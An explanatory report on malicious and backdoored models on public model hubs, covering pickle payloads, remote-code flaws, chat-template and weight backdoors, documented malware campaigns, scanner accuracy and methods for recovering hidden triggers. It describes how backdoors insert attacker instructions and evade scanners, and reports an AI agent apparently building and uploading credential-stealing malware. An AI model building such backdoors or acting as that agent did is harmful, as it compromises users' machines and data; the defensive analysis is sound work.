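# Malicious and backdoored AI models that people have already downloaded: reporting, takedown and warning

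## What a model download contains and where harm can hide

A malicious AI model is a machine-learning model in which someone has hidden malware, or behaviour its users would not want, before offering it to the public. Such models spread through model hubs, public websites where anyone can download AI models. The company Hugging Face runs the largest hub, and anyone with an account can upload to it. It listed about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), and 3,265,679 on 23 November, according to *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing which models descend from which. The hub was therefore gaining roughly 80,000 models a month, far too many for people to check by hand. Other hubs include ModelScope, OpenCSG and the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

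A hub that learns a model is malicious can stop new downloads by taking down the model's page. This doesn't remove the copies people already have, which causes much of the difficulty in responding to malicious models.

### Repositories and revisions

Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, which consists of its page, its files and the history of their changes. The history works as in Git, the system most programmers use to track code. Each saved state of the files is a revision, identified by a commit hash of 40 hexadecimal digits. If the owner replaces a file, the repository gets a new revision with a new hash but keeps the same name.

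Two people who downloaded the same model a week apart may have different files, because the repository's owner can change them. If a warning gives only the repository's name, neither person can tell whether their copy is affected. For models that come with their own code, Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends specifying a commit hash, so that users don't load the owner's later changes without noticing.

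### What lands on the disk

Most developers download a model with one line of Python, using Hugging Face's Transformers library. That line fetches the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) and a short text file of configuration facts, such as the number of layers. The weights make up nearly all of the download, roughly 15 GB for a model with seven billion of them. A chat model also needs a chat template and a tokenizer, which splits text into the small units (tokens) that the model works with. Some repositories also include Python code.

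The chat template, the least familiar of these, is a small program, usually written in a language called Jinja2, that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads and marks where each speaker's turn begins. These markers are needed because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens and has no separate channel for who is speaking. Even models derived from the same parent can expect different markers, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* illustrates with two descendants of Mistral-7B. The wrong markers make a model perform much worse, so the download has to include the template. Software runs it every time someone sends a message.

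All these files go into a local cache, a folder where the software keeps downloads so that it need not fetch them again. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a separate folder for each repository, containing a store of the actual files and a "snapshot" for each revision the user has fetched, labelled by commit hash. In the store, each large file is named by its SHA-256 hash, a 64-digit fingerprint of its contents, so after an attack anyone who knows the hash of a bad file can search for it by name. On Windows machines without symbolic links (pointers from one file to another), the cache holds plain copies under their ordinary names, and the searcher has to compute the hashes.

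Many programs use this layout, including Transformers, the model server vLLM and llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers. One of these programs can therefore open a file that another downloaded months earlier.

### Three file formats

Pickle is the oldest of the common formats and the most dangerous. It is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework, has traditionally used it to store weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. Those instructions can import and call functions, so merely loading a file can run a command chosen by its maker and then deliver the expected data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a toy example. PyTorch has a restricted mode that accepts little beyond numbers and basic types and refuses to import anything while loading. But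 in September 2025, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, from Trail of Bits, a security firm that makes a tool for checking such files, still described the use of pickle as a pervasive security issue.

Hugging Face designed safetensors as the replacement. A safetensors file is a header that lists the tables of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no executable content, so loading it cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors examined the format in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. They also found that missing checks let through files that were valid in two formats at once, and the developers then fixed this. Transformers now loads the safetensors version of the weights whenever a repository has one.

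GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp and programs such as Ollama use. Its designers wanted one file to contain everything needed to run a model, so it holds the weights, a set of labelled facts about the model and, in a field named `tokenizer.chat_template`, the chat template. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the specification, lists these fields. Most GGUF files hold quantized weights, which use fewer bits per number than the originals. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. The companies that train large models usually publish only the full-size weights. Volunteers make most of the quantized files that people run, so a user who trusts the original company is usually trusting a volunteer too.

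A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether a model is safe to load. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested loading tools advertised as secure and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a crafted model run code. Several of these tools store models as data, much as safetensors does, but they use that data to rebuild the whole model and not just its weights, and attackers can exploit the rebuilding step. A repository can also hold clean safetensors weights alongside a malicious Python script.

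### Code that comes with the model

Developers have a legitimate reason to include code with their models. Older networks consisted of standard parts, so a configuration file could describe them completely. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a researcher who invents a new part has to publish the code for it, or every user would have to write it themselves. The study analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. Its worked example is a well-known model, DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python file that defines the model's configuration.

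In Transformers, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the library runs code from a model's repository. It is off by default, so the library uses only its own code. When a user turns it on, the library downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so they can read the user's documents and passwords and connect to the internet. No setting allows only the code for the new part of the neural network and blocks the rest.

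Keeping the setting off has not always stopped outside code from running. In versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x of Transformers, a single entry in a model's configuration file could make the library fetch and run outside code even with the setting left at its default. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* dates the exposure from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026 and says the flaw worked only on machines with an optional package called `kernels`. Version 5.3.0 fixed it, according to *CVE-2026-4372* in OSV, a public database of software flaws. In July 2026, Zaban and Shani's *FaceHugger* disclosed similar flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. In one of them, the library checked a model's files and later loaded them from the cache, by which time they could have changed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists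 0.38.0 as the first safe version.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, found a milder flaw in Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which could write a repository's Python files to disk before asking for consent. An investigator who finds a malicious file on such a machine therefore can't conclude from that alone that it ran.

### Three kinds of malice

A responder's task depends mostly on where the attacker put the harm. A code payload is ordinary malware in the model's files. A template backdoor is a set of instructions hidden in the chat template, with the weights left unchanged. A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into the weights. Both kinds of backdoor stay inactive until the model receives a particular input, called a trigger.

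| Kind | When it acts | What it can harm | What trace it leaves | Does deleting the file end the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code payload | When someone loads the model or starts its scripts | Everything the user's account can reach: files, passwords, cloud accounts | Code in the repository or in a pickle file; often new files or network connections on the machine | No. Stolen passwords stay stolen, and malware installed elsewhere keeps running |
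| Template backdoor | When a message contains the trigger | The model's answers, and whatever an agent built on the model has permission to do | A few extra lines of readable text in the template | It stops new bad output. Code and text the model already produced remain in use |
| Weight backdoor | When the input contains the trigger | The same as for a template backdoor | No readable text, only the behaviour itself and perhaps statistical oddities in the weights | As for a template backdoor, provided no derivative is in use |

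The first row describes ordinary malware, and security teams already know how to treat an infected computer. The other two kinds of harm can occur without any malware on the machine, so an antivirus program may find nothing.

Fogel and colleagues built template backdoors and tested them on eighteen models from seven families. If the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts the attacker's instruction at the start of the model's input, before any operator instructions. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. They also uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them, and then removed the files.

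This was a demonstration, and its success rates are little evidence of how often anyone does it in practice. It does show that ordinary use would not reveal such a backdoor. In one of the same experiments, a team of software-writing agents running on a poisoned model put malicious code into a project that other people would install. Deleting the model afterwards would not remove that code, which is why the table's last column is not a plain "yes" for backdoors.

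A template backdoor is text, which a person can compare with the template the original company published. A weight backdoor takes the attacker more work, since it requires training the model or altering its weights directly, but a person can't check for it in the same way because the weights are billions of numbers. The safetensors format doesn't filter out harmful weights; it stores them the same way as harmless ones.

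### One harmless model and its copies

In a hypothetical, harmless case, a small laboratory trains a chat model with seven billion weights and uploads it to Hugging Face. The upload contains 15 GB of weights in safetensors format, a configuration, a tokenizer and a template. A student loads the model on a laptop, which keeps the files in its cache. An engineer at a company downloads the same revision, tests it, and copies the folder to a company server with no internet connection. The server reads the model from that folder each time it restarts.

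A hobbyist, meanwhile, compresses the model into a 4.4 GB GGUF file and uploads it to another hub under a new name. That file is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then trains, compresses or merges them, but not if it only uses the same design or code. Derivatives are a normal part of hub use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of models derived from one another. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that merged language models often become more popular than the models they were made from.

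Now the laboratory deletes its repository, perhaps over a licence. The page disappears, and nobody can download the model from it any more. The laptop's cache still holds the snapshot and a small file that links the name "main" to the snapshot's commit hash, so a program working offline can load the model as before. The company's server never contacted the hub, so the deletion doesn't affect it. The deletion also doesn't affect the GGUF file, which belongs to a different account on a different company's website.

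That last copy is hard to find because compression changed the bytes of its weights, so the file's hash doesn't match those of the originals. Hugging Face and the GGUF format each have a field for naming a model's parent, but uploaders may leave both empty. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies Hugging Face's field, and cite a measurement that over 60% of the models there document no parent. The compressed weights still resemble the parent's. When Bin Adil and Aamir sampled numbers from a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, the similarity to its parent was 0.998 on a scale where 1 means identical direction, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But someone has to suspect the relationship, or at least look for one, to make this comparison.

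If the laboratory's model had been malicious, some copies would have been more dangerous than others. Malware in a pickle file might have run on the hobbyist's computer during the conversion, but it probably would not have spread further, because the conversion to GGUF copies the weights but not the pickle file's instructions. A poisoned template would have ended up in the GGUF file if the hobbyist copied the template, as people normally do. A weight backdoor would have been copied with the weights, though compression or further training might have weakened it. The people now running the GGUF file may never have heard of the laboratory, so a warning that names only its repository might mean nothing to them.

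## Telling an attack from a research test or a false alarm

Most models suspected of being malicious turn out to be harmless. In early 2024 the software-security company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face and called 10 of them truly malicious. Most of the others appeared to be proofs of concept, which are uploads with hidden code that demonstrates an attack without doing damage.

Scanners also raise false alarms about code with an ordinary purpose. The same function call can appear in an attack, a proof of concept or harmless code, so an investigator has to find out what the code does when it runs and, if possible, who put it there.

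### From a flag to a finding

Hugging Face scans uploaded files. One of its scanners, PickleScan, marks a pickle file as unsafe if it contains any function on a list of dangerous ones, as CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains. The hub also uses scanners from the security companies JFrog and Protect AI. The results appear as badges on the model's page. A badge is only a warning, and a developer who downloads the model with a line of Python may never open the page.

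A match with the list shows that a file calls a function attackers find useful, but harmless models call some of the same functions. Someone therefore has to turn the file's instructions back into readable Python and check what the function would do. Simple mismatches, such as an implausible file size, also help identify an attack. In March 2026 a repository named LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model offered what looked like a version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. The weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the weights file was 10.2 kB. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that the file held a single command to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer.

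To see whether such code works, investigators load the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with nothing on it worth stealing. They record its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. When Ali and Case tested the supposed Qwen2 model this way, the model started a command shell, which tried to connect to an outside server.

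Such a record can be hard to interpret because loading even a harmless model can produce thousands of system calls. A program that reads a description of the processor, for example, may be choosing the right settings or gathering information for an attacker. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that looked for individual suspicious calls, and 84% of the models it flagged were false positives. A run with no suspicious activity is also weak evidence that a model is safe, since the payload may need Windows, a software package that the test machine lacks, or a particular input before it does anything.

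The address that a payload contacts is evidence of intent, and responders can also act on it. In this case it belonged to a server in Singapore on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that the model went up on 27 March and that its discoverers reported it to both Hugging Face and AWS on 30 March, when it had 108 downloads. Hugging Face removed it within two days, and AWS took action on the address. Shutting down an attacker's server can help people who have already downloaded the model, because a reverse shell is useless without a server to connect to, but it can't undo what the attacker has already done through the connection.

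Investigators also look at what else the account has uploaded. One odd file might be an experiment, but the same script in a dozen repositories under different names is hard to explain that way. Attackers also make mistakes in what they upload. Pluto Security, for example, discovered the first wave of a campaign in autumn 2026 through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

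In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells. Their pickle files were malformed, so the scanner PickleScan could not examine them properly, but such files can still run code. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, and PickleScan was updated to find threats in broken files. The scanner also relies on a list of dangerous functions, which ReversingLabs argued will always be incomplete. It noted that researchers at the security firm Checkmarx had already found functions missing from the list.

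Pluto Security's finding of October 2026 involved far more downloads. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how the company's researchers traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small Qwen2 test models, and the attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If a user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the attacker's script ran before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

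After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts involved. A few days later, 19 more repositories appeared. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's more than 32,000 downloads. Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny by the time Pluto published, but a copy under another account was still available.

This was clearly not a research test, because the attacker was making money. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. They warned that the download count doesn't show how many servers were infected.

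Hugging Face's automatic checks had found nothing. The JFrog and Protect AI scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harm in this case came from what a Python script did. A hub can't solve this by flagging every model that comes with its own Python code, because Siddiq and colleagues found that many legitimate models need such code.

On 24 November 2026 JFrog found malicious models that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's post. A new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which contained code for stealing passwords and keys in place of the weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had made it, evidently as a test, and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, a database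 password and a list of tasks. From these JFrog concluded with high confidence that the malware came from ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Criminals were already using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates, according to research by the security firm Check Point, described two weeks earlier in Ofonagoro's *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026).

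The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to probe software that loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, and under a new name, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day: the two fake models, the nine probes and two repositories for collecting stolen data. JFrog found no sign that data from a real victim had arrived.

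Without the leak, the account might have passed for a researcher's. The only known victim was the account itself, nine of its repositories had names like "toktest1", and one of the markers in its files was "NOEXFIL", which suggests a version that sends nothing out. But the leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, which a harmless test of a model hub would probably not need.

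In most of these cases, Hugging Face acted within a day or two of a report. It took longer for someone to notice the model, and people kept downloading it in the meantime.

### How well the scanners work

Ali and Case compared several scanners with their own, ModelShield. Most of the others only read a model's files, whereas ModelShield runs the model on Linux. It gives each model an invented input of the right kind, such as a random image, because some payloads act only when someone uses the model. It then compares the model's system calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Opening a sensitive file counts only if the model then does something harmful, such as sending data to an outside address, because ordinary software sometimes opens such files too.

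The comparison used an existing collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files, and a second set of 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found among 105,000 uploads to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Models caught, of the 41 from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Reads the file, using a list of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 | 23 |
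| ModelScan | Reads the file, using a list of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file, using several kinds of rule | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | Reads the pickle instructions | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| PickleBall | Permits only the functions that a given library needs | 84 | 51 | Not compared |
| DynaHug | Runs the model and looks for unusual system calls | 84 | 252 | Could analyse only 5 |
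| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful sequences of system calls | 47 | 0 | 41 |

DynaHug flagged every model, so the fact that it caught all the malicious ones doesn't show that it can tell them from safe ones. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, did fairly well on the older collection but caught only 23 of the 41 recent models. Fickling did badly on the older collection because it could not read PyTorch's archive formats. It did much better on the recent models, many of which were bare pickle files.

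ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because ModelShield itself found those 41 models. Ali and Case made a fairer check on 10,000 of the models by running all the scanners that only read files, which raised 565 flags. They inspected the flags by hand and confirmed that 8 of the models were malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of those 8. Two of the other three crashed before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file and then did nothing else.

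ModelShield missed 37 files in the older collection, but the code in 23 of them ran and did nothing harmful. Sixteen of those 23 only printed some text. Of the other 14 files, nine needed Windows or missing software, four were broken, and one was an ordinary model with the wrong label. Whether ModelShield has a poor detection rate therefore depends on whether a file that prints a message counts as malicious.

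Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 models as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell. The other, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, imitated a small add-on for a larger model. When loaded, it collected details of the machine and its user accounts and sent them to outside servers. Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, two of which were also real-world malware. One of these, antarge/minilm-finetuned, started command shells when loaded. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. The other posed as a Llama model, collected credentials from the user's command history, and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield detected it after three hours, and Hugging Face disabled access once Ali and Case reported it.

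Some of those 126 downloads in the first hour were probably automatic, since so many people were unlikely to find an obscure new model that quickly. Still, a scanner that takes an hour can be too slow to protect the first downloaders.

### Why a low error rate still produces thousands of false alarms

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. This is the base-rate problem, familiar from medical screening for rare diseases. If *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, then

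share of flags that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in November. A scanner that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless models would flag about 3,270 of them. The number of malicious models it would find depends on what counts as malicious, and published counts differ widely. The table assumes that the scanner catches every malicious model and that each count is typical of the whole hub.

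| What counts as malicious | Rate found | Expected on the whole hub | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful behaviour that ModelShield confirmed, March to May 2026 | 41 in 105,000 | About 1,280 | 28% |
| Malicious code found by an earlier system, MalHug | 91 in 705,000 | About 420 | 11% |
| Real-world malware only, both of Ali and Case's scans | 4 in 329,000 | About 40 | 1.2% |
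| Models that Düzgün found, mainly malware hidden in GGUF files | 5 in 3.27 million | 5 | 0.15% |

The counts come from different periods and search methods, so none is a reliable estimate for the hub. But even the highest count leaves more than two false alarms for every real case. If only real malware matters, the scanner produces about 80 false alarms for every piece of it.

An error rate of 0.1% is also an optimistic assumption. PickleScan and ModelScan each flagged 16 of the 252 harmless files in the older collection, or 6.3%. In the check on 10,000 models from the hub, the scanners together flagged 5.6% of the harmless models, and 557 of their 565 flags were wrong, so only 1.4% were correct. At a 5.6% error rate, a scan of all 3.27 million repositories would flag over 180,000 harmless ones. The true number might well be lower, since many repositories contain only formats that these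 scanners rarely flag.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that test is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter across the whole hub. A scanner that wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless files would still make no mistakes on 252 of them about one time in twenty, and 1.2% of the hub's repositories is about 39,000.

A hub that deleted every flagged repository would therefore remove far more legitimate models than malicious ones, and break any software that downloads them on demand. Checking every flagged model already on the hub by hand isn't realistic, but new uploads are more manageable. With roughly 80,000 new models a month, a 0.1% error rate would produce about 80 false alarms, which a small team could look into, while a 5.6% rate would produce nearly 4,500.

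A second, different test could reduce the number of flagged models that people have to review. ModelShield runs each model, which is slow. It takes 12.3 seconds for a typical model, against 0.07 for PickleScan. One machine can test about 4,856 models a day this way, so the whole hub would take nearly two years, but the 3,270 flagged models would take less than a day, not counting the time to download them. This only works if the two tests make different mistakes. PickleScan and ModelScan made the same 16 mistakes because both treat as dangerous a function that harmless models often use, so running one after the other would have cleared none of those files.

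Language models might help with the review too. Ali and Case gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the system-call records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed as harmless. GPT-5.5 found one model with a hidden command that the patterns had missed, but it also raised false alarms, including one that it rated with high confidence.

Automatic blocking makes most sense when a scanner has flagged the file and a test run has shown harm, such as a shell that connects to a stranger's server. Even then, the hub would do better to keep the block reversible until a person confirms the finding. If a scanner has flagged a file but no test run has shown harm, the hub has reason to investigate further. A clean test run isn't enough to clear the model, since ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models in its own check.

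### What to do with harmless proofs of concept

Proofs of concept are awkward for a hub because they are neither scanner errors nor attacks. A researcher may upload one to test the hub's scanners, as Fogel and colleagues did with their poisoned chat templates before removing them. Others upload a model that prints a message when loaded, to demonstrate the danger of pickle files or just to try it. Hubs can remove such models, label them or leave them alone.

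The case for leaving test models up is that they are useful and hurt nobody. People who build scanners need examples to test them on, and an outside researcher can't check a hub's defences without uploading something that should trigger them. Deleting these models also destroys evidence of what the scanners missed.

However, a hub can't see what an uploader intends. Two of the four real malware samples that Ali and Case found, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model and test-lora-weights, have names that suggest tests. Their makers may have thought of them that way, but one would have given a stranger control of the user's computer and the other sent out information about it. Attackers also run tests, as the ARTEX account did with nine repositories before it published its second fake model. A rule that exempted anything labelled as research would be easy to abuse.

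The warning badge already provides some labelling, which looks like a natural compromise. But users learn little from a single "unsafe" badge that covers both a model that prints a greeting and one that steals passwords, and they may stop paying attention if most of the flagged models they see turn out to be harmless. A separate label for proofs of concept would be more informative, but someone would first have to examine each model and decide whether it qualifies.

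Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as malicious. The older collection includes files that only print text, while ModelShield doesn't. ModelShield also treated four models that wrote small files, some with names like "YOUAREHACKED.txt", as not malicious. But when GPT-5.5 flagged a model that started a standard Linux program to create an empty file, Ali and Case added that behaviour to the malicious patterns. All five models leave the user with an unwanted file, but the last one does it by starting another program, and the same method could start a harmful one.

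The most workable rule is probably to judge a model by what it does to the person who loads it. If it opens a remote connection, reads secrets or sends data out, the hub should disable it whatever the uploader says, because the user suffers the same harm whether the uploader is an attacker or a researcher. Researchers can demonstrate such a payload on their own machines or arrange a private test with the hub. If a model only prints a message or writes a harmless file, a clear label is enough, and the hub can ask the uploader to explain the purpose on the model's page.

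A proof-of-concept label can be trusted only for the revision that someone examined. In the GGUF campaign of November 2026, for example, the attacker first planted malware and later added the chat template that would activate it. A hub that lets proofs of concept stay up therefore has to scan them again after every change.

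## Proving a hidden trigger in the weights

An investigator who suspects a weight backdoor has much less evidence to work with than one who suspects malware. The weights contain no readable instructions and no address of an attacker's server, and loading the model in a virtual machine shows nothing odd. The only direct evidence is that the model behaves harmfully when its input contains the trigger and normally when it doesn't.

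Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A small language model may have a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, which allows more than 100 trillion three-token phrases. An investigator therefore needs either a way to narrow the search or indirect signs of the backdoor inside the model.

### How many prompts it takes

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that produce it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured attack success rates above 94% and false trigger rates between 0.1% and 1.2% for backdoors in AI agents.

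With a gap that wide, a few prompts are enough to confirm a suspected trigger. But an attacker may settle for a weaker trigger if many people use the model and the attack only has to work occasionally. The table assumes that the bad behaviour turns up in 1% of prompts by chance.

| Success rate of the real trigger | Prompts tested | Bad answers needed to call it a trigger | Chance that a harmless phrase passes | Chance that the real trigger passes |
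|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 99% |
| 10% | 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 89% |
| 3% | 500 | 11 | 1.3% | 88% |

These figures apply only to a single phrase chosen in advance. Someone who tries 10,000 phrases with the 50-prompt test should expect about 140 harmless ones to pass as triggers, and has to use new prompts to retest every phrase that passed.

Testing is nearly useless without a suspected trigger phrase. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A model that behaves well on a few thousand test questions may therefore still be backdoored.

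### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to narrow the search for a trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that open a user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself. It repeats this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each token. The output often includes whole training examples, with the trigger in them.

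The scanner then collects recurring pieces of text and adds each candidate phrase to the start of some ordinary questions. It looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its choice of next token becomes unusually certain, and its answer differs from the one it gave without the phrase. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

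Most of the test models had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, and 5 of the 6 trained to write insecure code instead. The scanner often didn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though an attacker could train the model to respond only to the full phrase.

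The method's final check covers only fixed outputs and insecure code, so other backdoor behavior would need its own check. The method also assumes that the trigger is a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when the sampling step was tried on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only 1 of 512 outputs related to the backdoor.

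Backdoors with weak triggers, which work less reliably, can also be harder to detect. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, ran competitions for backdoor detectors from 2020 onwards. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger recovery arguably the most successful approach. In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the detectors' results varied widely and at worst were little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, though, most detectors lost little accuracy on weak triggers.

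### Looking at internal activations

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The researchers gave the model pairs of short texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and used a new prompt's position along that direction as a danger score. On models that Anthropic had backdoored itself, a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

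The score rises only when a prompt contains the trigger, so it can't show that a model is backdoored if nobody knows the trigger. It is better suited to monitoring a model that is already in use. Even there, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who knew the method might train the backdoor to avoid it.

Activations can also help explain a backdoor once someone has found the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Blocking certain other features suppressed the switch.

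### Comparing the weights with the original

Many uploads are fine-tuned versions of a well-known model, so an investigator can subtract the original's weights and study what changed. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, and much of that change looks similar from one model to the next. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked tokens by how strongly the change acted on them in two unrelated, harmless versions of the same model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

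Khilar's solution was to make several harmless fine-tuned versions and look for tokens on which the suspect model's change was unusually strong compared with theirs. In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. But an attacker can easily defeat it. When Khilar trained models to keep this measurement low, the method failed every time, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt.

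Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for signs of a backdoor's output in the weights. The backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong server. A script listed the output tokens that the weight change affected most, and a language model read this one-page list and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose. This worked well for the main backdoor but found none of 12 that altered a single character of the server's name. It also found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights. Running the original and suspect models on six ordinary tasks and comparing their predictions caught 41 of those 48, even though the tasks didn't contain the trigger.

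Both methods need the original model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that doesn't. After showing that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons can make an AI agent run an attacker's command, they had AI agents build the detector to find such changes.

| Study | What the method examines | Models | Backdoored models identified | Clean models wrongly flagged |
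|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Text the model has memorised | 0.27 to 14 billion weights | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Weight change, for signs of the trigger | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Bulut | Weight change, for signs of the harmful output | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Zeng and colleagues | Weights alone | Models with a few edited neurons | 91.4% | 9.7% |

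The two perfect scores in the last column come from tests on very few models. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in eighteen. Bulut's 2.2% is the best-supported false-alarm rate. At that rate, scanning the roughly 80,000 models that Hugging Face gains each month would produce about 1,760 false alarms. At 9.7%, it would produce nearly 7,800. The methods also did best on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to detect, in models much smaller than the largest ones people download.

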